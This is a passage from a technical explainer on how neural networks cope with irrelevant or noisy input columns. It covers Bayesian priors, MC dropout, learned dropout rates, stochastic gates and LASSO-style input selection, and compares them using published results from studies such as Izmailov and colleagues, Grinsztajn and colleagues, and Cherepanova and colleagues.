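MC dropout is still used, often with settings chosen for accuracy. In *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026), a search over dropout rates found the highest accuracy between 8 and 18 per cent, and the final network used 12.5 per cent. Choosing the rate by accuracy can give the right amount of uncertainty, as in the one-weight example, but it may not in a network where thousands of weights share that rate. Calibration therefore has to be tested separately, on data like those the network will be used on.

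### Inputs that never varied in training

Even a perfect approximation to the posterior would not guarantee robustness to noisy inputs. The failure that Izmailov and colleagues found arises because, when an input is zero in every training example, its weights keep their prior distribution. This happens however large the training set is, as long as those weights are independent of the others under the prior.

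The same holds for any direction in which the training inputs do not vary. A rotation can turn that direction into a single column without changing a Gaussian prior with equal variances. The column is constant, so the network's constant terms can absorb it, which reduces the problem to the previous case. For example, a study of 20,000 genes in 200 patients has at least 19,800 such directions.

In a linear model, this does not affect the average prediction because the positive and negative weights cancel, but they do not cancel after a ReLU unit. If w is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation s, the average of max(0, wc) is about 0.4 · s · |c|, so a new input value c shifts the output. The effect grows with the number of such inputs. Suppose 100 inputs were zero throughout training and each then receives noise with a standard deviation of 3. If the weights have a prior standard deviation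 of 0.1, the sum entering each first-layer unit changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 × 3 × √100 = 3.

Izmailov and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 units on clean handwritten digits and tested them on corrupted ones. They compared the MAP solution, a Gaussian approximation with independent weights, and a nearly exact posterior sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The table shows the percentage of digits each network classified correctly.

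| Test images | MAP | Factorised Gaussian | Nearly exact posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6 | 62.5 | 43.2 |
| Motion blur | 86.7 | 82.2 | 82.1 |
| Changed size | 77.6 | 70.5 | 69.5 |
| Changed brightness | 50.6 | 68.9 | 22.3 |
| Added stripe | 34.1 | 47.7 | 34.8 |
| Edges only | 68.0 | 70.0 | 63.3 |

The three methods were almost equally accurate on clean digits, but Gaussian noise lowered accuracy by 55 percentage points for the nearly exact posterior and 28 for the MAP solution. The factorised Gaussian approximates the posterior more crudely, yet it was at least as robust as the nearly exact posterior on every corruption. Because it treats the weights as independent, it generally cannot reproduce the prior's wide spread along a direction that combines many inputs. It can do so for a single input that is always zero, which may be why noise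 still lowered its accuracy more than the MAP solution's.

A more targeted test supports the explanation. Izmailov and colleagues added noise along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. The MAP solution's accuracy barely fell, while the Bayesian average lost much of its accuracy. When they added noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were about equally robust.

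Small datasets can cause the same problem without any corruption. With 50 training digits, the Bayesian network was right 53.4 per cent of the time and the MAP solution 66.4 per cent. With 100 digits, the figures were 65.4 and 74.3 per cent, and with 1,000 they were almost equal. Fifty images of 784 pixels leave at least 734 directions without data, and new digits are likely to vary along some of them.

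Once there are more examples than columns, the data limit the weights of an irrelevant column that varies during training, and the posterior over those weights narrows around zero as the number of examples grows. The failure is therefore worst for inputs that become noisy only after training and for tables with more columns than rows.

### Changing the prior

A sparse prior does not fix this for a Bayesian average. The Laplace prior corresponds to an L1 penalty, so its MAP solution sets the weights on an unused input to zero, but a Bayesian average still draws these weights at random from the Laplace distribution. Izmailov and colleagues tested this prior in convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. The Bayesian average did no better than random guessing on foggy digits and on digits with altered brightness, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90 per cent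 accuracy on both. Other heavy-tailed priors helped with some corruptions but did not solve the problem.

Izmailov and colleagues' own prior, EmpCov, gives the weights entering each first-layer unit a Gaussian distribution with covariance

αΣ + εI,

where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs, I is the identity matrix, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small positive number. Along a direction with input variance v, the weights have a prior variance of αv + ε. If α = 1 and ε = 0.0001, for example, the prior standard deviation is about 1 where the inputs have a variance of 1, and only 0.01 where they do not vary at all. New noise in a direction without training data therefore has little effect.

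EmpCov made fully connected networks more accurate on corrupted digits and convolutional networks more accurate on corrupted colour photographs, often bringing them close to deep ensembles. It helped convolutional networks less on digits, and it failed when Izmailov and colleagues added ten pixels that revealed the correct digit in the training images but not in the test images. A fully connected network with EmpCov was then 87.0 per cent accurate, compared with 90.8 per cent for the standard Gaussian prior and 88.7 per cent for the MAP solution. The misleading pixels varied strongly across the training images, so EmpCov allowed them large weights.

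### Why MC dropout avoids the worst of this

MC dropout largely avoids the problem because its trained weights are close to the MAP solution, and multiplying the near-zero weights on an unused input by a mask keeps them near zero. Izmailov and colleagues offer this explanation, but their table of corruptions does not include MC dropout. The protection also depends on the L2 penalty, because without it the unused weights would stay at their random starting values.

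Being Bayesian therefore doesn't by itself make a network robust to noise inputs. The nearly exact posterior was much closer to the Bayesian ideal than MC dropout, yet noise hurt it more than it hurt ordinary training. A Bayesian neural network can be robust, but only if its prior keeps the weights on useless inputs small.

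## Can a network learn which inputs to drop?

Standard dropout uses one fixed rate for all inputs, so it drops useful inputs as often as useless ones. Several methods instead learn a separate dropout rate, or a separate amount of noise, for each input or weight. If the learned rate for an input reaches 100 per cent, the network has removed that input permanently. The idea is older than dropout and began with Bayesian neural networks whose priors differ between inputs.

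### Automatic relevance determination

David MacKay and Radford Neal developed automatic relevance determination, or ARD, in the 1990s. The usual Gaussian prior gives every weight the same variance, 1/l². ARD gives the outgoing weights of each input j their own variance, 1/lⱼ², and estimates these variances from the data. Training alternates between fitting the weights and adjusting each lⱼ to raise the evidence. For given values of lⱼ, this is an L2 penalty with a separate strength for each input. If an input is useless, its lⱼ becomes very large, which keeps its weights near zero.

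Take the earlier linear example, with n = 1,000, σ = 1 and five informative columns out of 500. Noise alone gives the least-squares weight zⱼ of an irrelevant column a variance of σ²/n. The evidence is highest when the prior variance accounts for whatever is left over:

1/lⱼ² = max(0, zⱼ² − σ²/n).

ARD therefore removes a column if its least-squares weight is within one standard error of zero. The standard error is σ/√n, or 0.032 here. ARD multiplies every other weight by 1 − σ²/(nzⱼ²), so 0.5 becomes 0.498 and 0.04 becomes 0.015. An irrelevant column's weight is more than one standard error from zero 32 per cent of the time, so ARD keeps about 157 of the 495 irrelevant columns, mostly with small weights. Its excess risk is 0.17, better than input dropout but worse than LASSO.

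MacKay's ARD entry won a prediction competition by a significant margin, according to *Bayesian nonlinear modeling for the prediction competition* (1994). Neal's *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* also found a Bayesian approach effective at identifying relevant inputs. In a small demonstration program by Nabney, the target is a noisy sine wave of the first input, the second input is a noisy copy of the first, and the third is irrelevant. The fitted prior scales reflect this order of importance, but three inputs are far too few to test the method.

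*Bayesian neural networks for classification* is less favourable to automatic relevance determination (ARD), which it tested on four synthetic and four real problems. It found ARD useful only for networks with many hidden units and datasets with many irrelevant variables. It also found that choosing between models by their evidence requires five to ten times as many examples as weights. At that ratio, a network with 256,000 first-layer weights would need more than a million examples.

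### Sparse variational dropout

ARD adjusts the prior, whereas variational dropout learns the relative noise α of each weight along with its mean θ. Kingma and colleagues had capped α at 1. Molchanov, Ashukha and Vetrov removed the cap in *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks* (2017).

The training problem came from writing a random weight as θ(1 + √α · ε), where ε is standard Gaussian noise. The gradient for θ then contains √α · ε, which dominates when α is large. Molchanov and colleagues instead wrote the weight as θ + sε and learned s directly. The weight has the same distribution, with α = s²/θ², but the noise no longer multiplies the gradient for θ.

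The divergence from the prior falls as α grows, so minimising it makes the weights noisier. Extra noise on a useful weight makes the predictions worse, which keeps α low. For a useless weight, α keeps growing, and θ shrinks towards zero because a smaller θ adds less noise to the predictions. In the linear example, the best θ for a given α is zⱼ/(1 + α). Molchanov and colleagues remove a weight after training if log α exceeds 3, which corresponds to a dropout rate above 95 per cent.

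In the linear example, this objective gives the same cut-off as ARD. The dropout noise grows without limit when the least-squares weight is below one standard error, so the method again keeps about 30 per cent of the weights on noise inputs. Its log-uniform prior has the faults described in the previous section. *Bayesian Sparsification Methods for Deep Complex-valued Networks* (2020) describes a 2018 variant that replaces this prior with a Gaussian ARD prior, which gives the same cut-off in this example.

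Like an L1 penalty on every weight, the method removes individual weights rather than whole inputs. Molchanov and colleagues removed 98.9 per cent of the first-layer weights in a network with 300 first-layer units trained on handwritten digits. If the removals were independent, only about 4 per cent of the pixels would lose all 300 of their weights. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) notes that one can instead learn a single dropout rate for each neuron, and doing this for the inputs would let the network drop whole inputs.

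Molchanov and colleagues made every input irrelevant by giving the digits random labels, rather than adding irrelevant inputs to a dataset. A network with ordinary dropout at a rate of 0.5 memorised the labels. Sparse variational dropout removed every weight and predicted a constant, which is the right answer. However, when they applied it to a network that had already memorised the random labels, the network retained them.

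The initial weights also matter on ordinary data. If training starts from random weights, the method can remove many of them before they become useful, which lowers accuracy. Molchanov and colleagues recommend starting from a trained network or introducing the divergence term gradually.

### Why a learned rate needs a penalty

It is simpler to learn a keep probability qⱼ for each input. For uncorrelated columns with a mean square of 1, dropping input j some of the time adds

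½(1 − qⱼ)zⱼ²

to the expected training error, measured as half the mean squared error. This is never negative, even for an irrelevant column, because its least-squares weight fits some of the noise in the training sample. The training error alone therefore favours qⱼ = 1 for every input, and the learned dropout switches itself off, much as the input rate did in Concrete Dropout.

Adding a cost of λ for each input kept changes the total to

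½(1 − qⱼ)zⱼ² + λqⱼ.

This is linear in qⱼ, so the best value is at one end of its range. The network should always keep the input if |zⱼ| is above √(2λ) and always drop it otherwise. Like LASSO, the method penalises using an input, so it keeps only inputs that improve the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. Unlike LASSO's penalty, this one doesn't depend on the size of the weight, so it doesn't shrink the weights of the inputs it keeps. Dropout at a fixed rate has no penalty for using an input and only shrinks the weights, like ridge regression.

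In the table, LASSO and the learned rates use the same threshold, 0.11. In the last column, the same total signal is again spread over all 500 inputs.

| Method | Irrelevant columns kept, of 495 | Excess risk, 5 informative inputs | Excess risk, 500 weak inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input dropout, best shared rate | 495 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| ARD | 157 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| LASSO | 0.2 | 0.07 | 1.2 |
| Learned rates with a cost per input | 0.2 | 0.01 | 1.3 |

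Learned dropout rates do best by a wide margin when few inputs matter, but they do slightly worse than always predicting the average when every input matters a little. These figures also depend on training finding the best rates, which is easy for uncorrelated columns in a linear model but not in a network.

### Dropout feature ranking

Chang, Rampasek and Goldenberg (2017), in *Dropout Feature Ranking for Deep Learning Models*, apply this penalty to the inputs of a trained network. They use the same smooth substitute for the dropout mask as Concrete Dropout. Every dropout rate starts at 0.5, and training lowers it for inputs the network needs and raises it for the others. They then rank the inputs by their final rates.

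The first simulation had 10,000 examples and 40 inputs, 20 of which were informative, with steadily decreasing importance. The score was the rank correlation between a method's ranking and the true order of importance. A perfect ranking would score about 0.935 rather than 1, because the 20 noise inputs tie for last place. Dropout feature ranking scored 0.933, so it put nearly all the noise inputs at the bottom. A much simpler method, which replaces one input at a time with its average and measures how much the error rises, scored 0.928. When the target depended on products of pairs of inputs, dropout feature ranking scored 0.909 and the simpler method scored 0.910.

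LASSO scored only 0.10 in the first simulation, even though the target had no interactions. The low score probably comes from how the study turned LASSO's results into a ranking, since ranking the inputs by their plain correlation with the target scored 0.90. The study does not count correct and false selections, because the method ranks the inputs and the user decides where to cut off the ranking.

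### Stochastic gates

Yamada, Lindenbaum and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates*, train the network and the selection together. Each input passes through a gate

gⱼ = max(0, min(1, μⱼ + εⱼ)),

where μⱼ is a learned number and εⱼ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The gate multiplies the input, so 0 blocks it and 1 lets it through unchanged. Values in between make the gate a relaxed version of an on/off switch, which gradient descent can adjust. The penalty is λ times the expected number of open gates,

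λ Σⱼ Φ(μⱼ/0.5),

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below a. All gates start at μⱼ = 0.5, where each is open 84 per cent of the time.

In an example training step, two inputs both have gates at the starting value, λ is 0.1 and the step size is 0.1.

1. Draw the noise, say 0.2 for the first gate and −0.7 for the second. The first gate is then 0.7. The second would be −0.2, so it becomes 0.
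2. Run the network on 0.7x₁ and 0, and compute the training error.
3. Backpropagate the error to the weights and the gates. Suppose the error falls at a rate of 0.3 as the first gate opens. The second gate gets no gradient from the error, because a small change in μ₂ would leave it closed.
4. Add the gradient of the penalty, which is 0.48λ, or 0.048, for both gates.
5. Update the weights as usual and the gates by the step size times their gradients. The first μ rises from 0.500 to 0.525, and the second falls to 0.495.

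At the next step, new noise may open the second gate and give its input another chance. Yamada and colleagues found that without noise, an input that training removed early never came back. The noise also helps against the rescaling loophole in LASSO for networks, because a network that made μⱼ small to reduce the penalty and enlarged the input's weights to compensate would make erratic predictions. After training, the gate is fixed at max(0, min(1, μⱼ)), which removes every input whose μⱼ is zero or less.

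Yamada and colleagues tested the gates on Madelon, an artificial classification problem with five informative inputs and 495 irrelevant ones. They used 600 examples, 450 for training, and repeated the test 20 times. The gates had the highest F1 score for selecting inputs, ahead of LASSO and three methods based on decision trees, although the tree methods ranked the informative inputs about as well. They did not report separate counts of correct and false selections for this comparison.

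The results on a second version of Madelon are clearer. It had 1,500 examples and 500 inputs: five informative, 15 random mixtures of those five, and 480 of pure noise. The gates made no false selections over a wide range of λ. They also consistently kept five inputs over a wide range, and accuracy was highest with five.

In a linear test with 64 inputs, ten of them informative, the gates needed fewer examples than LASSO to select exactly those ten. *Support Recovery with Stochastic Gates* (2021) gives theoretical results for large samples, but only for linear models. The gates are still used, for example in *GRAFT* (2026), which selects inputs for predicting survival times, with λ fixed at 0.01.

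### DropLasso

Another option is to keep the dropout rate fixed and select inputs with an L1 penalty. Khalfaoui and Vert (2018), in *DropLasso*, did this for linear models of gene activity in single cells, where measurements often record active genes as zero. They proved that, with squared error and standardised columns, DropLasso is equivalent to the elastic net, an older method that combines L1 and L2 penalties. For uncorrelated columns, it applies LASSO's soft thresholding and then multiplies the result by q.

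Their simulation had 100 inputs, ten of them informative, and 100 training examples. They set random entries of the table to zero and measured the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

| Entries set to zero | Elastic net | Dropout | DropLasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.641 | 0.626 | 0.642 |
| 20% | 0.612 | 0.613 | 0.625 |
| 40% | 0.557 | 0.551 | 0.565 |
| 60% | 0.528 | 0.525 | 0.542 |

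On intact data, the elastic net was as accurate as DropLasso and better at selecting the right inputs. DropLasso selected them better only when most of the entries were missing. Its advantage is therefore in handling corrupted readings, and it showed no sign of helping against irrelevant columns. Even that advantage is uncertain, because Khalfaoui and Vert chose λ by performance on the test data and fixed the balance between the two penalties in advance for each method.

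### Instability and simple pruning

A method can predict well and still select different inputs each time it runs. Yamada and colleagues compared their Gaussian gates with hard-concrete gates, an earlier design whose noise has heavier tails. They trained networks to distinguish the digits 3 and 8 using about six pixels, from 20 random starts. The two designs were almost equally accurate, at 92.4 and 91.7 per cent. But the hard-concrete gates selected very different pixels from run to run, and the number selected had a variance of 3.8, compared with 1 for the Gaussian gates.

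The number of inputs dropped also depends on the penalty strength, λ. Chang and colleagues got nearly identical dropout rates from five random starts on a medical dataset, but a large λ removed most of the inputs and a small one removed none. They used values from 0.001 to 1 across datasets.

The largest test of learned sparsity removed weights rather than inputs. Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019), in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, compared sparse variational dropout and hard-concrete gates with magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights during training. They ran more than 4,000 experiments on a translation model and an image classifier.

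On translation, both learned methods did slightly better at low and moderate sparsity, but magnitude pruning did best at high sparsity. It also trained 1.65 times as fast as variational dropout. On images, variational dropout matched or beat basic magnitude pruning. When Gale and colleagues left the first layer intact, pruned the last layer less and trained for longer, magnitude pruning did better than variational dropout at all but the highest sparsity levels. In hundreds of attempts on images, the hard-concrete gates either removed nothing or reduced accuracy to chance.

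One reason may be that gates can behave differently in training and in use. A gate that closes 10 per cent of the time in training stays open afterwards, so the network looks sparser in training than it is in use. The comparison is weak evidence of which inputs each method would keep, because the first layer of the image classifier held only 0.037 per cent of the weights. But it does show that good results on small datasets may not hold for larger models.

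### SAND and later tests on inputs

Methods that charge for each input require the modeller to search for a λ that keeps a reasonable number of them. Pad, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *SAND*, let the modeller set this number, k, directly. During training, their method replaces each standardised input with

aⱼxⱼ + (1 − aⱼ)eⱼ, subject to Σⱼ aⱼ² = k,

where eⱼ is Gaussian noise, usually with a standard deviation of 1.5. An input with aⱼ = 1 arrives intact, and one with aⱼ = 0 is pure noise. Because the total is fixed, raising aⱼ for a useful input lowers it for the others. They become noisier and thus less useful, which pushes their values down further. After training, SAND keeps the k inputs with the largest aⱼ and needs no retraining.

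Pad and colleagues added 100 noise inputs to six sensor readings used to recognise people's activities, in a dataset of about 2.26 million examples. Each method selected six inputs (k = 6) in each of ten runs, making 60 selections per method. Group LASSO and batch-wise attenuation, another way of learning a mask over the inputs, both did better than SAND.

| Method | Correct selections | False selections | Accuracy |
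|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-wise attenuation | 60 | 0 | 91.0% |
| Group LASSO | 59 | 1 | 91.0% |
| SAND | 58 | 2 | 89.7% |
| Sequential LASSO | 56 | 4 | 90.8% |
| Sequential attention | 50 | 10 | 90.1% |

A network with all 106 inputs was 89.0 per cent accurate. With so many examples, the noise inputs did little harm. The other methods also retrained the network after selection, which may partly explain their higher accuracy.

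Madelon was harder, with 500 inputs, 2,600 examples and k set to 5. SAND was 73.2 per cent accurate, compared with 61.2 per cent for group LASSO, 86.2 per cent for batch-wise attenuation and 57.5 per cent for a network given all the inputs. Raising the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 3 cut SAND's accuracy on Madelon from 74.1 to 64.6 per cent, although Pad and colleagues describe SAND as insensitive to the amount of noise, which is roughly true of their other datasets.

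*AutoNFS* (Wydmański and Śmieja, 2025) also uses gates with a penalty per input, and reports that λ = 1 works well across datasets. Its tests used 11 datasets in which half of the columns were artificial. On a dataset of song release years, the gates kept 69 inputs when the artificial columns were random, but only 28 when they were noisy copies of real ones. The real columns were the same in both cases, so the number of inputs kept is not a reliable count of the informative ones.

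## What happens when noise inputs are added to real data?

Most of the evidence so far comes from theory, simulations and small datasets. Adding noise columns to real tabular data reduced the performance of plain networks more than that of decision trees, even after researchers had tuned the networks' dropout rates. Selecting inputs before training restored much of the lost performance.

### Noise columns in ordinary tables

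Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, collected 45 tables on subjects such as house prices, credit and particle physics. They left out images, time series and problems that a linear model solves almost as well as a complex one. They also removed missing values and limited the training sets to 10,000 rows. Each table had at least four columns, at least about 3,000 rows, and fewer than one column for every ten rows.

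They compared three tree methods with four networks. A random forest averages many decision trees grown on random samples of the data. The other two tree methods, XGBoost and another form of boosted trees, add trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The networks were a plain feedforward network, a ResNet, which adds skip connections between layers, and two transformers, FT-Transformer and SAINT. The transformers turn each column into a list of numbers and combine the lists by attention, a weighted average whose weights depend on the data.

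For each model and dataset, Grinsztajn and colleagues tried about 400 random combinations of settings and kept the one that did best on validation data. The tree methods did best no matter how many combinations were tried. To find out why, they altered the tables with numerical inputs and two classes. The benchmark lists 15 of these, with 5 to 54 columns.

In one experiment, a random forest ranked the columns by importance, and the least important ones were removed. Boosted trees lost little accuracy without the lower-ranked half of the columns. Boosted trees trained only on the removed columns predicted poorly, so most of those columns were uninformative, not just copies of better ones. Removing them narrowed the performance gap between the ResNet and the other models, while adding columns of independent Gaussian noise widened it. The noise hurt the ResNet more than the FT-Transformer.

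Noise columns do not explain the whole gap between trees and networks. When Grinsztajn and colleagues smoothed the training targets, the trees lost much of their accuracy, while the networks lost almost none. Real targets often change abruptly as an input changes, and trees fit these jumps more easily than networks do.

### The networks already had dropout

The ResNet's search covered dropout rates from 0 to 0.5 in two places in each block of layers, along with an L2 penalty. The plain network's search covered the same range of dropout rates. If dropout at these rates had protected the ResNet from noise columns, its search would have found a setting that closed the gap.

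The dropout rate also made little difference on the original tables. Grinsztajn and colleagues trained a random forest to predict each run's score from its settings and dataset, and measured how important each setting was to the predictions. For the ResNet, the learning rate had an importance of 0.08, the two dropout rates 0.02 and 0.01, and the L2 penalty 0.00. These are averages over datasets, so the dropout rate could still matter on some tables.

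The search did not include input dropout or an L1 penalty on the first layer, so the experiment cannot show whether either would have helped the networks. XGBoost, however, could build each tree from a random subset of the columns. The limit of one column per ten rows also excludes the hardest cases, such as 20,000 genes in 200 patients. With training sets of 50,000 rows, the gap between networks and trees shrank in most cases, as expected if the networks were overfitting.

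### Rotating the data

Grinsztajn and colleagues tested the role of rotational invariance by applying a random rotation to the inputs in both the training and test data. The ResNet's accuracy hardly changed. Every other model got worse, and the ranking reversed, with the networks now beating the trees and the ResNet beating the FT-Transformer.

A rotation mixes some of every noise column into every new column, so a tree can no longer avoid the noise by never splitting on those columns. When the researchers removed the less important half of the columns before rotating, the models other than the ResNet lost less accuracy. The ResNet had gained almost nothing from the original, unrotated columns, so it behaved much like a rotation-invariant method, even if it was trained with an optimiser such as Adam, which breaks exact invariance.

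All the columns had the same Gaussian distribution before the rotation, so the informative columns did not differ from the others in variance. An invariant method can use such a difference to find a sparse signal.

### Tuned combinations of regularisers

In *Well-tuned Simple Nets Excel on Tabular Datasets*, Kadra, Hutter and colleagues (2021) reached a more favourable conclusion about plain networks. They used a network with nine layers of 512 units and searched for the best combination of 13 regularisers on each of 40 classification tables. The options included dropout, an L2 penalty, skip connections, averaging the weights over training, and several ways of altering the training examples, but not an L1 penalty. One of the alterations, Cut-Out, hides part of the input, much as input dropout does. The search could take up to four days per table.

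The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on each class. Dropout alone beat the unregularised network on 30 tables and did worse on eight. It matched XGBoost overall, with 19 wins, 19 losses and two ties. The tuned combination beat dropout alone on 30 tables. It beat XGBoost on 26 and lost to it on 12.

Grinsztajn and colleagues point out that some of these tables come from board games, where the inputs fully determine the target, and that the tuned networks do especially well on them. Three of the 40 tables are clearly of this kind. Without them, the combination still beats XGBoost on 24 tables and loses on 12, so the networks' lead is only partly due to the games.

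The study also includes five datasets with more than one column for every ten rows, the kind that Grinsztajn and colleagues excluded. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent, and its column counts include the target.

| Dataset | Rows | Columns | No regulariser | Dropout alone | Tuned combination | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 452 | 280 | 38.0 | 38.7 | 61.5 | 48.8 |
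| CNAE | 1,080 | 857 | 87.5 | 90.7 | 95.8 | 94.9 |
| Christine | 5,418 | 1,637 | 70.9 | 70.8 | 74.3 | 74.8 |
| Dilbert | 10,000 | 2,001 | 96.9 | 96.7 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Mfeat | 2,000 | 217 | 97.8 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 |

Dropout alone helped noticeably on only one of the five wide tables, while the combination gained at least two points on four. Other regularisers therefore produced most of the improvement, although the results do not identify which ones. Kadra and colleagues used a single training, validation and test split per dataset, so the test set for arrhythmia had only about 90 patients. Their results show that a plain network can do well on wide tables after enough tuning. They added no noise columns, however, so the results do not show that the network learned to ignore useless inputs.

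### More noise and larger datasets

In *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning*, Cherepanova, Levin and colleagues (2023) added useless columns to 12 real tables until these made up either half or three quarters of the total. Many of the tables had far more than the 10,000 rows used in the earlier tests. A plain network's accuracy fell more steeply on average than XGBoost's, while the FT-Transformer was about as robust as XGBoost.

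They then tested which selection methods restore the lost accuracy. Each method ranked all the columns, and the researchers trained a new network on the highest-ranked ones, keeping as many as the original dataset had. They tuned both the selection method and the new network on validation data and averaged the results over ten random starts. The table shows the plain network's accuracy, in per cent, on five of the classification datasets with random Gaussian columns added. The last three columns give the method that selected the inputs.

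| Dataset | No selection, half noise | No selection, three quarters noise | Group LASSO, three quarters noise | Deep Lasso, three quarters noise | XGBoost, three quarters noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye movements | 53.8 | 50.2 | 55.5 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Gestures | 46.6 | 41.7 | 43.2 | 47.9 | 58.3 |
| Higgs | 79.8 | 77.8 | 80.9 | 81.4 | 81.0 |
| Jannis | 70.3 | 67.1 | 71.7 | 72.1 | 72.0 |
| Otto products | 77.3 | 74.9 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 80.4 |

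Without column selection, raising the share of noise from half to three quarters made the network worse on all 12 tables. When three quarters of the columns were noise, using group LASSO on the first layer to select columns improved the network on all 12. This is direct evidence on real data for the penalty that Grinsztajn and colleagues left out. However, the researchers told every method how many columns to keep, which a modeller with a new table would not know.

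The loss in performance is surprisingly large for tables with this many rows. Jannis has about 84,000 rows and 54 original columns, so it has 216 columns when three quarters are noise. With 50,000 training rows, the least-squares formula gives an excess risk of only 0.004σ² for 216 columns. Yet the network scored about five percentage points lower than one trained on well-chosen columns. This is likely because a network can also fit interactions between columns, and the noise columns raise the number of possible pairs from 1,431 to 23,220.

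The FT-Transformer was only relatively robust to noise. When half the columns were noise, selecting inputs with XGBoost raised its accuracy on eye movements from 67.3 to 72.5 per cent. The plain network gained the same 5.2 points. The FT-Transformer gained less than the plain network on six of the eight classification tables and more on gestures.

### How Deep Lasso works

Deep Lasso, which Cherepanova and colleagues introduced, penalises the effect of an input instead of its weights. Training minimises

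training error + λ Σⱼ ‖gⱼ‖,

where gⱼ is a list with one entry per training example. Each entry is the rate at which the training error changes when input j changes slightly in that example. If the network ignores input j, every entry is zero. After training, the method ranks the inputs by the length of gⱼ.

The name comes from the linear model, where the prediction changes at the rate wⱼ when input j changes, in every example. A penalty on the gradients of the prediction would therefore contribute √n · |wⱼ| for each input, which is the LASSO penalty up to a constant factor. Using the gradients of the error instead multiplies each example's gradient by the size of its error, so the penalty weakens as the model fits the training data better.

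With a first-layer penalty, a network can lower the penalty by shrinking its first-layer weights and enlarging later ones, without changing its function. Deep Lasso also avoids this problem, because its penalty depends only on the function. It requires extra computation, because each training step has to differentiate a gradient.

### Three kinds of extra column

Real datasets seldom contain columns of pure noise, so Cherepanova and colleagues also tested two kinds of extra column that carry some information. The first kind was a copy of an original column with Gaussian noise added. This resembles measurement error, except that the clean column stays in the data, so the best possible predictor gets no worse. The second was the product of two randomly chosen original columns, a kind of feature data scientists often add on purpose. The table gives each method's average rank, from 1 (best) to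 9 (worst), over the 12 datasets when three quarters of the columns were extra and a plain network made the predictions.

| Selection method | Random noise | Noisy copies | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 2.08 | 2.58 | 5.00 |
| Deep Lasso | 2.33 | 1.42 | 2.17 |
| Separate test of each column | 2.50 | 7.50 | 7.25 |
| Random forest | 2.91 | 4.92 | 5.08 |
| Linear LASSO | 4.33 | 5.00 | 3.67 |
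| Adaptive group LASSO | 4.33 | 4.92 | 2.67 |
| First-layer group LASSO | 4.41 | 3.25 | 3.33 |
| LassoNet | 4.75 | 4.33 | 4.83 |
| No selection | 7.41 | 7.58 | 4.92 |

Pure noise is the easiest kind to remove. Testing each column separately for a linear relation with the target did better than every LASSO method except Deep Lasso. The LASSO methods tended to rank random columns higher than the tree methods did. Adaptive group LASSO was hardly better than ordinary group LASSO, although in theory it finds exactly the right inputs given unlimited data.

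With random noise inputs, linear LASSO performed about as well as the network versions. This differs from the results of Du and colleagues' simulations, probably because real targets usually have a stronger linear trend.

Tests that score each column separately did poorly with noisy copies, probably because a noisy copy of a strong column can correlate with the target more than a clean but weaker column does. A penalised model fitted to all the columns together can give the copy less weight because it adds little to the original. Deep Lasso did best on this task, though XGBoost was slightly ahead when the final model was an FT-Transformer.

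Products can carry useful information, so removing the wrong columns can do more harm than keeping them all. On the Covertype data, a network with all the columns was 96.9 per cent accurate, compared with 48.8 per cent after selection by separate tests. On the ALOI data, selection by XGBoost cut accuracy from 95.2 to 45.9 per cent.

Ranks also don't show how small most of the differences are. On Higgs with three quarters random noise, all eight selection methods gave an accuracy between 80.9 and 81.4 per cent, against 77.8 per cent with no selection. Selecting inputs at all mattered more than the choice of method.

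### Inputs that matter only in combination

Selection is much harder when there are few rows and the informative inputs affect the label only in combination. In *How good Neural Networks interpretation methods really are?*, Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2023) built artificial tables with 1,000 rows and up to 2,048 columns, of which two to six were informative. In the "ring" problem, the label is positive when two inputs, plotted against each other, fall on a ring. In the XOR problem, the label depends on whether two inputs are on the same side of 0.5.

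They tested 20 ways of ranking the inputs. Some, such as LassoNet, select inputs during training. Others, such as saliency maps, measure how strongly a trained network's output responds to each input. The 20 also include random forests and mRMR, which looks for columns that share information with the target but not with one another. The table gives the percentage of informative inputs that each method ranked at the top, averaged over data tables of all widths.

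| Method | Ring | XOR | Ring and XOR combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0 | 54.5 | 88.8 |
| mRMR | 100.0 | 12.5 | 81.7 |
| LassoNet | 34.8 | 81.8 | 44.6 |
| Saliency maps | 25.8 | 53.8 | 35.0 |
| DeepPINK | 17.4 | 17.4 | 20.4 |

These averages overstate how well the methods handle noise, because they include tables with few or no noise columns. On the ring problem, every model except the random forest predicted almost at random once the table had more than 32 columns. Interpreting a network cannot show which inputs matter if its predictions are no better than chance.

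The ring is easy for trees because each informative input alone gives some information about the label. XOR is harder because neither input is informative alone, so a tree, which chooses one split at a time, has no basis for splitting on either of them first. LassoNet did best on XOR, with an area under the ROC curve above 0.9 for tables of up to 512 columns.

The 1,000 rows contain enough information to solve the XOR problem. A table of 2,048 columns has about 2.1 million pairs of columns. The XOR rule matches every label when applied to the true pair, but would match only about 59 per cent of labels by chance when applied to the best noise pair. Checking every pair would therefore find the answer, so the networks fail because of how they learn. Passemiers and colleagues used small networks with an L2 penalty, early stopping and a little input noise. They kept these settings the same for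 all table widths, and more tuning might have helped.

### When the signal is weak

A few noise columns can also ruin a network trained on hundreds of thousands of rows. In *Back to the Roots*, Finke, Hein and colleagues (2023) studied searches for unknown particles in simulated collisions. A classifier learns to distinguish about 120,000 collisions that may include something new from a larger set of ordinary background collisions. Only 772 collisions in the first set contained the new particle. The rest had the same distribution as the background, so almost all the labels were noise.

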